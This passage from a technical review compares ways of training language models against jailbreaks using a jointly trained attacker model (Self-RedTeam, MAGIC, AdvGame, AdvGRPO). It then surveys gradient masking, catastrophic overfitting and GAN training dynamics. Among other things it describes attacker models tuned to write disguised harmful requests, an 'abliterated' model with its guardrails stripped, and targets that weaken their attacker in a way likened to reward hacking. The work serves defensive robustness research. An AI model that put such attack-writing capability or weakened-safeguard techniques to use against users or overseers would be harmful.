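MAGIC gives the attacker and target entirely separate weights, and its results seem to support separation more strongly. On HarmBench, Wen and colleagues measured attack success of 23.7 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model and 5.5 per cent for MAGIC. At 14 billion parameters, the figures were 8.3 and 1.3 per cent, so MAGIC's lead persisted in the larger model, unlike the adapters' lead.

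Part of that lead probably comes from the choice of judge, because Qwen3Guard supplied MAGIC's training rewards and also graded these tests, while the Self-RedTeam models had trained with WildGuard. Wen and colleagues also ran five adaptive attack methods on the 7-billion-parameter models with GPT-4o as judge. MAGIC still did better against all five, by 4 to 12 percentage points.

MAGIC's ablations give a further reason not to credit its lower attack success to separate weights. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 44.2 per cent of the time against Self-RedTeam and 19.8 per cent against MAGIC, but only 12.7 per cent against a version of MAGIC's target trained on plain harmful requests with no attacker. That version was a poor model, complying with just 49.6 per cent of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, but it shows that MAGIC's other training choices can lower attack success far below Self-RedTeam's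 without an attacker. Attacks also succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time against a version trained with a frozen attacker, which complied with 91.6 per cent of the harmless prompts, compared with 96.8 per cent for full MAGIC. None of the ablations used a single model as both attacker and target.

AdvGame is no more conclusive, because even its closest variant to Self-RedTeam changes the rewards as well as separating the models.

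### The case for sharing

Liu and colleagues report that self-play needs no more GPU memory than training the target alone on fixed attacks. It takes 44 to 48 per cent longer, because the model also has to write the attacks.

They also have the best evidence against the strong form of the self-agreement argument. If sharing weights removed the pressure on the target, self-play should work no better than training on fixed attacks. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 27.2 per cent of the time after self-play and 51.4 per cent after training on fixed attacks. On HarmBench the figures were 4.6 and 8.3 per cent. Compliance with harmless XSTest questions was similar, at 97.1 and 96.8 per cent, so extra refusals do not explain the difference. When both training mixes included ordinary question-and-answer examples, the WildJailbreak gap narrowed to 37.2 against 50.5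 per cent. A shared-weight attacker can evidently be useful, at least in a model of that size.

Sharing weights requires care with the rewards. When the target is winning, its rewards might be around 2 and the attacker's around −2. If training compared every output with the average across both roles, which would be about zero, even an unusually good attack with a reward of −1 would count as a failure, and every update would discourage the model from writing attacks. Self-RedTeam therefore subtracts each role's own average and divides by the spread of that role's rewards, so the −1 attack counts as a success. Liu and colleagues found this step critical.

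### Attackers that refuse to attack

Paulus and colleagues warn that self-play can encourage an attacker to refuse to write attacks. This would be a degenerate equilibrium in which the target is safe from the attacker because the attacker no longer produces attacks. Self-RedTeam's faithfulness bonus gives some protection, since a refusal in place of a harmful prompt would probably be judged harmless, and the attacker would lose the bonus.

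Some models refuse to write attacks even before joint training begins. Paulus and colleagues wanted an attacker based on Llama 3.1, but the ordinary version refused, so they used an "abliterated" version with its safety guardrails removed. Wen and colleagues encountered the same refusals, so they first trained MAGIC's attacker on examples that included 8,800 harmful requests rewritten with 20 strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning that connected each original request to its disguised version.

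Separate weights let a designer make the attacker more willing to attack without affecting the target's safety training, whereas with shared weights the change affects both. Liu and colleagues tried Self-RedTeam on ordinary and abliterated versions of Llama 3.1. Training made both much safer, but HarmBench attacks still succeeded 22.1 per cent of the time against the abliterated version, compared with 14.4 per cent for the ordinary one. The abliterated version also complied with fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts, 80.6 against 93.6 per cent. The ordinary version's improvement shows that self-play can work even when a model is initially reluctant to attack, but a shared starting model has to suit both roles.

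Releasing a shared model is also a problem because joint training rewards it for following the attacker's instructions, and a user could paste those instructions into the released product. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model which can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a target, though "necessarily" is too strong if the model would write a disguised request but never answer one. A developer who trained separate models or adapters can release the target and withhold the attacker.

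On this evidence, separate adapters are the sensible choice when the model is small or memory is limited. For a larger model, where full training did better on most safety measures, a designer could train all the target's weights and give the attacker an adapter on the frozen reference copy. The KL penalty already requires that copy, so the separate attacker would add little memory.

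## Stopping the target from weakening gradient-based attacks

Giving the attacker its own weights does not stop the target from weakening attacks that still depend on the target's weights. Image classifiers, for example, usually train against attacks that a formula computes from the classifier's own gradients. The classifier can then lower its loss either by learning to resist strong attacks or by changing its gradients so that the formula produces weak ones.

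Language-model attackers trained by reinforcement learning don't read the target's gradients, so this exact failure doesn't apply to Self-RedTeam or MAGIC. But the image experiments show unusually clearly how a target can weaken its attacker, because researchers can compare the training attack with a stronger one on the same image.

### One-step and multi-step attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In most of this research, "slightly" means that no colour value in the image moves by more than ε, often 8 on a scale of 255. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct class y a low probability, so an attack looks for a change that raises L. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

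x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓ L shows whether increasing each colour value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is linear in the image within that range, no allowed change raises the loss more.

The standard multi-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a change δ of zero or a random one and repeats

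δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε).

Each step is smaller, with size α, and recomputes the gradient. Clipping keeps δ within the allowed range. Computing the extra gradients makes training much slower, so researchers keep returning to one-step attacks.

### How one step can miss

Imagine an image with a single value that an attack can change by δ, measured as a fraction of ε. Suppose the loss near this image is

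L(δ) = 0.2 + 0.3δ + 0.9δ² − 1.2δ³.

| Change δ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.00 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the correct class | 14% | 65% | 82% | 65% | 82% |

The slope at δ = 0 is 0.3, so FGSM moves right to δ = 1, where the loss is the same as before. The target appears to have resisted the attack, although a move to δ = −1 would have fooled it. Training uses only the loss at δ = 1, so it does not directly reduce the loss at δ = −1.

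Small steps from δ = 0 would climb to about 0.63 and stop there, at a loss of 0.45, so they would miss the weak point too. An attack that started anywhere left of −0.13 would climb to −1, which is why careful testers restart PGD from several random points. A real image has thousands of values, so a multi-step attack has many more ways around a bump like this.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) measured a similar pattern in a real classifier trained with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy stayed high when they moved images by 6/255 in FGSM's direction, but dropped sharply when they moved them by only 2/255 in that direction or by 6/255 in the opposite direction. When a model's gradients mislead attacks but the model isn't robust, researchers call this gradient masking.

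### From label leaking to a degenerate minimum

An early sign of the problem was a classifier that did better on attacked images than on clean ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on a mix of clean and FGSM-attacked ImageNet images. It classified 76.6 per cent of clean images correctly and 86 to 89 per cent of attacked ones. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to each image, and they believed the network had learned to recognise the pattern each label left.

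To remedy this, they computed the attack from the class that the network considered least likely. This stopped the leak but did not make the network robust. At ε = 16/255, it classified 73.9 per cent of images correctly after this one-step attack, but only 1.5 per cent after the multi-step version. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports higher accuracy on attacked images when the attack never used the true label. The paper suggests that a step along the gradient had begun to lower the loss. This explanation fits the curve above better than a leaked label does.

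Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a more general explanation. One-step training minimises the loss at x_adv, and a flexible enough network can do this in at least two ways:

- The loss is low for every allowed change, so the network is robust.
- The loss is low at x_adv but high elsewhere in the allowed range, because the one-step attack no longer finds the worst change.

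Training can't distinguish between these outcomes. Tramèr and colleagues call the second a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system maximises its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. They tested for it by comparing an ordinary ImageNet network with one that Kurakin's team had trained on one-step attacks.

| Measure | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
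|---|---|---|
| Loss from a one-step attack, as a share of the loss from a multi-step one | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Errors under a one-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Errors when a small random step comes first | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The last two rows show that little of the apparent robustness was real, since a random step, which contains no information about the network, was enough to get past most of it. The trained network's gradients were also larger on average than the ordinary network's, so its loss had not simply become flat.

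Attacks computed from the trained network were also weaker against other models. They fooled a separate, undefended network 31.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for attacks computed from the ordinary network. The target had therefore learned to weaken the attack as well as resist it.

### Borrowing attacks from other models

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a remedy called ensemble adversarial training, which generates some of the attacks from other networks whose weights are fixed. These attacks often work on the target too, and the target's training cannot weaken them because they are computed from another network's gradients. For each batch, the training program picks either the target or one of the fixed networks as the source of the attacks.

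They tested the resulting networks with attacks from networks not used in training. The highest error rate under these attacks fell from 40.8 per cent with ordinary one-step training to about 34 per cent. The target's gradients also became more informative. With three fixed networks, a one-step attack again reached 18 per cent of the multi-step loss, almost as much as on the ordinary network.

But the target remained about as vulnerable as before to multi-step attacks computed from its own weights. The attacks borrowed from other networks exploit weaknesses that those networks share with the target, so training on them does little to protect it against attacks designed for it alone. Ensemble training is therefore useful when outsiders can't obtain the weights, but it is a poor defence when the weights are public.

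### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that one-step training can produce real robustness if each attack starts from a random change to the input. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them with 50-step PGD attacks restarted ten times.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
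|---|---|---|---|
| One step from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

The runs that ended at zero had been fairly robust earlier in training, then lost that robustness abruptly. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records a collapse in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero within about an epoch (one pass through the training images), while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent.

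Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the fall in robustness took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent, so someone who watched only that would have thought training was going well. Accuracy under a weak, three-step attack was just as misleading, rising to 86 per cent while a ten-step attack was breaking the model.

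*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same failure with a one-step version of DeepFool, another gradient-based attack, so the failure is not specific to FGSM.

### Why random starts only postpone the collapse

Wong and colleagues thought random starts help by making the attacks more varied. FGSM from zero changes every value by exactly ε, up or down, whereas a random start also allows smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing a ten-step attack to change every value by exactly ε. Training on this attack gave 50.6 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5 per cent for the normal version, so the smaller changes were unnecessary.

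They argue that a random start helps because it makes the change smaller. With a random start and a step of α, where α is at most 2ε, the root-mean-square change per value is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

For α = 1.25ε this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. A shorter move stays closer to the region where the loss is nearly straight. If this explains the benefit of a random start, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well. It did, with 45.4 per cent accuracy against 45.6 per cent for the random start, when both runs stopped early enough to avoid a collapse. Random starts should also fail once ε is large enough, and at 10/255 their accuracy under PGD was again zero.

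Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, penalises the bending directly. It adds a charge to the loss proportional to

1 − cos(∇ₓ L(x, y), ∇ₓ L(x + η, y)),

where η is a random change within the allowed range. If the loss is straight, the two gradients point the same way and the charge is zero. During the collapse they recorded, this cosine had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05. The table shows accuracy under PGD, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

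| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One step, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| One step with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

Two-step training also breaks down at 16/255, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. Taking more steps makes an attack less vulnerable to misleading gradients, but every step still uses the target's gradients. GradAlign prevents the collapse at both sizes but makes one-step training about three times slower. At 8/255, two-step training needs fewer gradient calculations and gives slightly better results, so GradAlign is mainly worth using for larger changes.

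A very small part of a network can cause the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify responsible filters in deep networks.

### Newer explanations and repairs

Pan investigated why further training does not undo the damage. During a collapse under plain FGSM training, Pan compared the current weights with a running average of past weights, which was still robust. Along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5 per cent, but the model lost 69 to 77 per cent of its accuracy under a ten-step attack. Because the loss is almost flat along this line, its gradient does little to move the weights back towards the robust average.

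To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy on held-out images under a ten-step attack falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan's training method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this rule and in none of the four with it.

The rule can fail if the reset comes slightly late. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch, by which time the average had also deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94 per cent instead of 50.61. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are also compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. The rule works only with a training method that already keeps the average robust. It fails for plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts there too.

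*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a repair that tests the target on a held-out batch every 20 batches and, if it detects a collapse, switches to multi-step attacks for the next 20 batches. This repair doesn't need a robust average.

Teymourian and colleagues instead shorten the attack when the loss bends. Let g be the gradient before the step and g′ the gradient after it. Their measure of straightness is

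v = sign(g) · g′ / (sum of the absolute values of g).

If the loss is linear, g′ equals g and v is 1. The longest step the method allows is the smaller of 2ε and 0.02/(1 − v), with image values scaled from 0 to 1. At ε = 8/255, the step starts to shrink once v falls below about 0.68. Training can compute g′ during the weight update with little extra computation, so the method uses a running average of v from earlier batches to set the next step.

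On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, this method kept 35.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks. Two earlier methods that work on CIFAR-10 kept only 1.9 per cent. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to more varied steps, but their ablation suggests that the length of the steps matters much more. Removing the random variation lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 45.6 to 45.4 per cent, while removing the adaptive limit lowered it to 17.2 per cent.

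Other recent papers describe what changes inside the network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed model has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model learns to react to a hidden trigger. This resembles Kurakin's original idea that the network recognises the attack's pattern. These accounts may all be compatible, since a network that reacts to one pattern will also have a loss that curves sharply around that pattern.

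One-step training now works well on standard tests but is not dependable. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty fast methods and trained them under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods kept about 50 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.5 per cent for multi-step training, and took roughly 40 per cent as long. But one method, ELLE, averaged 32.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 25.3 points over three runs, roughly what two successful runs and one collapse would produce. Its average under a 50-step PGD attack was 47.2 per cent, so even a 50-step attack missed much of the loss in robustness.

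Training with multi-step attacks is safer when there is enough compute for it. A designer who trains with one-step attacks should test every saved version of the target against several kinds of attack, including one that does not use the target's gradients.

### Learned attack networks

Replacing the formula with a trained attack network does not necessarily solve the problem. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) jointly trains the classifier and a network that produces the changes, much like a generative adversarial network. One version of the attacker takes the classifier's gradient as an input, so a classifier that distorts its gradients could still mislead the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues had warned that a trained generator would need careful tuning to avoid similar degenerate minima, in which the generator or the classifier overpowers the other.

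*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) describes two such failures. The paper says that training both networks only on the classifier's usual loss produces weaker attacks, and that a generator that sees a single image or its gradient may settle on one subtle change. It presents these problems as reasons for its design, and this is weaker evidence than measuring a collapse.

The generator receives only random numbers and learns to push apart the target classifier's internal representations of clean and attacked images. This should make the attacks more varied. However, the generator's updates still pass back through the classifier's layers, so its training is not fully independent of the classifier's gradients.

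## Timing the updates to avoid mode collapse and oscillation

Baytaş and Deb worry that an attack generator may settle on one subtle change. Researchers have long had the same worry about generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks together, one that produces images and one that tries to tell them from real ones. GANs are prone to mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of image, and to oscillation, where the networks keep undoing each other's progress. Both problems depend partly on timing, meaning which network is updated first, how much it changes, and how recent a version of its opponent it trains against. Anyone who trains an attacker and a target together has to make the same choices with much less evidence to guide them.

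### Mode collapse and the order of play

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image G(z), and the discriminator D gives each image a probability of being real. The objective is

min over G of max over D of V(G, D), where V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z))).

The first average is over real images x and the second is over generated ones. The discriminator raises V by giving real images high probabilities and generated images low ones. If the generator matches the real images perfectly, the discriminator's best output is 1/2 for every image.

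In this formula the generator chooses first and the discriminator gives its best reply. In practice, training can't compute that reply before every update, so each update improves the generator against the current discriminator. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator gains nothing from variety, because its part of V is an average over the images it produces, and that average is lowest when it produces only the most convincing image. The discriminator then learns that this image is fake, and the generator switches to another one.

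*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with points on a plane instead of images. The real points formed eight small Gaussian clusters in a ring. An ordinary GAN put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and moved from cluster to cluster without ever covering all eight at once.

A short calculation shows how much the order of play matters here. If a cluster holds 1/8 of the real points and a share q of the generated ones, the discriminator's best reply on that cluster is D = (1/8) / (1/8 + q). If the generator puts all its output on one cluster, D is 1/9 on that cluster and 1 on the other seven. The table shows V after the discriminator's best reply, for a generator that spreads its output evenly over some of the clusters. Lower V is better for the generator.

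| Clusters covered | D on those clusters | V after the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0.33 | −0.95 |
| 8 | 0.50 | −1.39 |

A generator trained against the full reply would therefore spread over the whole ring.

The same reasoning applies to an attacker trained against a frozen target. Without a KL penalty or a reward for variety, the attacker maximizes its reward by repeating the most successful attack for each seed.

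*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode collapse to the loss rather than the order of play. The classic loss trains the discriminator only to separate real images from generated ones. If a single boundary can do that, the generator can succeed by moving every image just past it, even if they all end up in the same place. The paper instead uses a loss proposed by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, which depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a generated image and a real one. This effectively puts a boundary around each real image.

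AdvGame's pairwise judging also depends on score differences, but it doesn't give the same protection. Its judge compares two attacks from the same attacker, so the comparison leaves out the kinds of attack that the attacker has stopped writing.

### A game that goes in circles

Oscillation can occur even when each player chooses only one number. Suppose one player changes x to lower f(x, y) = xy, and the other changes y to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. This is a simple GAN in which every real data point is at 0, the generator always outputs x, and the discriminator scores how fake a point looks by multiplying it by y.

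If both players follow their gradients at the same time, with step size η, the updates are

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx.

When x and y are both positive, x falls until it is below zero. Then y starts to fall, which eventually makes x rise again, and the pair goes round the equilibrium like the players who keep switching in rock-paper-scissors. It also drifts outwards. The cross terms in the squared distance from the equilibrium cancel, leaving

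(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every step therefore increases the distance, however small η is. At η = 0.1, a pair that starts at distance 1 reaches a distance of 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 after 100 steps.

Updating x and y in turn, so that y's update uses the new value of x, stops the outward drift because it keeps x² + y² − ηxy constant. A pair that starts at x = 1 and y = 0 then circles the origin forever, at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03.

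Longer turns are riskier because taking N steps before switching has the same effect in this game as taking one step of size Nη. With η = 0.1 and turns of ten steps, the distance swings between 1 and 1.41. With turns of more than 20 steps, it grows without limit. This is a reason to give the target a turn before the attacker stops improving.

Extragradient updates move the pair towards the equilibrium. Each player computes a trial step, then returns to where it was and takes its real step using the gradient at the trial point. This multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, so the distance falls to about 0.61 after 100 steps. But each step needs two gradients, so with the same number of gradients as 100 ordinary steps, the distance falls only to 0.78.

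Average scores don't reliably show whether a pair is circling. The value of xy alternates between positive and negative, and its average over a full circle is close to zero, its value at the equilibrium. A heavily smoothed reward curve could therefore look settled while both players were still circling.

### What each remedy changes

**Unrolling**, which Metz and colleagues proposed, updates the generator as if the discriminator had already taken K more steps. In the xy game, those steps would change y to y + Kηx, so the first player now lowers x(y + Kηx) = xy + Kηx². The extra term pulls x towards zero. Metz and colleagues describe unrolling as a compromise between training against the optimal discriminator, which is ideal but infeasible, and training against the current one, which is often unstable. With unrolling, their generator covered all eight clusters.

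The computation required is a serious obstacle for language models. Each simulated update to the target would need new responses and new verdicts, and gradients can't pass directly through sampled text.

Using different learning rates doesn't help in the xy game. If x moves with step a and y with step b, bx² + ay² grows by a factor of 1 + ab at every step, so the circle becomes an ellipse that still expands. Martin Heusel and colleagues proved in 2017 that GANs with two learning rates can converge to a local Nash equilibrium, but the proof assumes that the discriminator would converge if the generator were held fixed. The xy game doesn't meet this assumption, because y grows without limit when x is held at a positive value. When the discriminator does meet it, a faster learning rate brings the discriminator closer to its best response before the generator's next update, which approximates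 unrolling with little compute.

**Gradient penalties** increase the discriminator's loss when its score changes steeply. R1 applies the penalty around real images, and R2 applies it around generated ones. Huang and colleagues explain that once the generator produces the right distribution, the discriminator should be flat, because any remaining slope would push the generator away again. In the xy game, a penalty of (γ/2)y² pulls the slope y towards zero, and the circles shrink whenever γ is greater than η.

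A KL penalty on both players of a language-model game probably has a similar damping effect. If we add a penalty of β/2 times the square of each player's own number to its loss in the xy game, with β equal to η, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks exactly as fast as with extragradient updates. But this penalty pulls the players to the equilibrium only because the equilibrium is at zero. In AdvGame, the penalty pulls each model towards its original version, so it makes training more stable but also keeps the target closer to how it behaved before training.

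**Judging samples in groups** helps the discriminator detect a lack of variety. PacGAN gives the discriminator several images at once, either all real or all generated. On the ring, two real points fall in the same cluster one time in eight, while two points from a collapsed generator almost always do. A discriminator that has learned to treat matching pairs as likely fakes will detect the collapse whichever cluster the generator moves to. Variety affects the generator's score even when the discriminator is fixed, because the score depends on pairs of outputs instead of single ones.

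A designer can use **weight averaging** in two ways. The first is to train as usual and return an average of the weights from many steps. If the players circle the equilibrium, this average lies nearer to it than any position they visited. The second is to generate training data with averaged models, which changes the training itself. This is harmful in the xy game because each player reacts to where its opponent used to be.

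The table compares these methods in the xy game, starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.1. The updates are simultaneous except where stated.

| Method | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous updates | 1.64 |
| Alternating updates | 1.02 |
| Alternating updates, returning the average position | 0.19 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Penalty on both players, β = 0.1 | 0.61 |
| Unrolling, one step | 0.58 |
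| Unrolling, five steps | 0.01 |
| Gradient penalty on y, γ = 1 | 0.01 |
| Training against a running average that keeps 95% of its old value | 20 |

Real networks have curved losses and millions of weights, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to them. The game is useful for showing which changes affect the circling itself.

### How stable GAN training is now

Huang and colleagues argue that GANs no longer deserve their reputation for being hard to train. They combined the loss based on score differences with both gradient penalties and tested it on Stacked MNIST, where each image contains three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations.

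| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced |
|---|---|---|
| Score differences | R1 and R2 | 1,000 |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Either | R1 only | Training diverged |

The two penalties together kept training stable, and the loss determined how much of the data the generator covered.

The runs with only R1 also show a limit of the theory. Huang and colleagues prove that their loss converges with either penalty, but only if training starts close enough to the equilibrium. Early in training the generated images look nothing like the real ones, so a penalty around real images barely restrains the discriminator elsewhere. In the runs that diverged, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. Varying the strength of R1 between 0.1 and 100 didn't help.

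With a larger network, Huang and colleagues' method, R3GAN, again produced all 1,000 combinations, compared with 992 for PacGAN and 940 for StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN. On photographs of faces, R3GAN had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 2.75, and StyleGAN2 had 3.78. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. They did not test high-resolution ImageNet or large text-to-image models.

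Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, used the same loss on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, approximating the penalties to save compute. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.18 while generating each image in a single pass. Making the networks larger caused training to diverge, because at the same learning rate a wider network's output changes more with each step, so they reduced the learning rate in proportion to the width. A medium-sized model diverged at the small model's learning rate, and the small model learned slowly at the medium-sized model's rate. An attacker and a target of different sizes may likewise change at different speeds even if their learning rates are equal.

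The evidence on variety is mixed. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) describes mode collapse as still the central concern with adversarial training. But Hyun and colleagues measured recall, the share of the real images' variety that a generator covers, at 0.572 for a GAN, compared with 0.525 for MeanFlow, a single-pass method without a discriminator. A well-tuned GAN can apparently match other fast generators for variety, at least on a standard set of images.

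Co-adaptation can still cause problems in long runs. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) trained a text-to-image generator against a discriminator. Images passed through a frozen image-recognition network, and random filters, drawn once at the start, mixed the network's output before it reached the discriminator. Image quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the two networks adapting to this one random view of the images. When they replaced the filters with newly drawn ones at six points in training, the average gap between the discriminator's scores for real and generated images dropped from about 5.0 to about zero. This alone is weak evidence, because a network trained on inputs mixed in one way would probably fail on inputs mixed in another, whatever the generator had done. In a more convincing test, they trained new, simple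 classifiers to separate real from generated images, and these had more difficulty with the original filters than with new ones. The generator had evidently removed the flaws that were visible through the original filters and left others in place.

Redrawing the filters every 5,000 steps improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. Two standard forms of data augmentation, the usual remedy for an overfitted discriminator, reached only 14.46 and 14.38. Each figure comes from the best version saved during a run, so the new filters improved peak quality as well as preventing the late decline. Redrawing them every 2,000 or 10,000 steps gave similar best results.

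The judge has a similar role in language-model training, and AdvGame and AdvGRPO both keep the same judge throughout. Periodically changing the judge or its instructions might prevent the same kind of adaptation, but this would need testing on language models.

### AdvGame's averaged weights

AdvGame uses weight averaging in both of the ways described above. Versions of the attacker and target with averaged weights generate the attacks and responses. Training updates the current models, and their new weights are then included in the running averages. When training ends, Paulus and colleagues use the averaged models as the final models.

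Removing the averages made the main version of AdvGame much less safe. In AdvGame-GRPO, however, adding them made the model much less safe. The table shows attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Test | Original model | AdvGame, averaged | AdvGame, current weights | AdvGame-GRPO, averaged | AdvGame-GRPO, current weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 33.6% | 14.9% |
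| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 8.5% | 49.5% | 55.6% | 22.3% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 10.3% | 25.0% | 63.7% | 31.7% |

The learning algorithms probably explain the reversal. The main version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one and can learn from another model's text. GRPO raises the probability of outputs that scored above their group's average, on the assumption that the current model is likely to produce such outputs. If an older, averaged model produced them, the update corrects behaviour that the current model may no longer have. With averaging, the GRPO target was no safer than the original model on HarmBench and much less safe on DAN.

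It is less clear why averaging helps the DPO version. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without it the models overfit to recent changes. The xy game does not support the idea that averaging reduces the oscillation between the players, since training against a lagging opponent made the circles grow much faster. The ablation changed both the model that wrote the training data and the model tested at the end, so some of the 15-point difference on HarmBench could come just from testing averaged weights. Training on text from the current models and returning an average at the end would separate the two effects.

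Anyone who wants to copy the method should also check how fast the average moves. Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.95 and call it a decay rate, which would normally mean that the average keeps 95 per cent of its old value at each step and so reflects roughly the last 20 steps. But their printed formula is

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current weights,

which keeps only 5 per cent of the old value. An average like that would be almost identical to the current model and could hardly make so much difference, so the usual meaning is more likely. They report that a small search over different values of γ made little difference.

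AdvGame also includes a form of lookahead that needs no extra responses. The judge compares two attacks using only the better of the target's two responses to each. The target's next update will make those responses more probable, so the attacker is in effect training against a slightly improved target. This resembles unrolling by one step. Paulus and colleagues found that it made the resulting target slightly better.

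### Switching roles in AdvGRPO

AdvGame updates both models at every step. In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues freeze one model while they train the other, and switch every ten steps. Before joint training, they train the attacker alone against GPT-4.1. To test these choices, they changed one at a time and trained each version with three random seeds for 300 steps. The table shows the mean attack success rate and the standard deviation across seeds.

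| Test | Switch every 10 steps, trained attacker | Switch every step | Untrained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 7.1 ± 1.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 32.1 ± 16.9% |
| DAN | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 1.9 ± 0.6% | 1.9 ± 0.5% | 3.1 ± 2.2% |

These results don't show that the switching interval matters. The HarmBench difference between intervals of ten steps and one step is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the one-step version "w/o Alternating", but its models are still updated in turn, so the experiment doesn't compare alternating with simultaneous updates either. The xy game suggests that the interval makes little difference as long as the total movement in each turn is small, and AdvGRPO uses a low learning rate and a KL penalty to limit that movement.

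The case for starting with a trained attacker is stronger. Starting with an untrained attacker led to higher attack success on all four tests. The HarmBench difference of 2.2 points is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three seeds. The WildJailbreak difference of 10.3 points is about the same as its standard error, because results with the untrained attacker varied so much.

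The mechanism is also plausible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start untrained, the target dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones. This is disengagement, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. If each attack either succeeded or failed outright, with a 1 per cent chance of success, 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain only failures.

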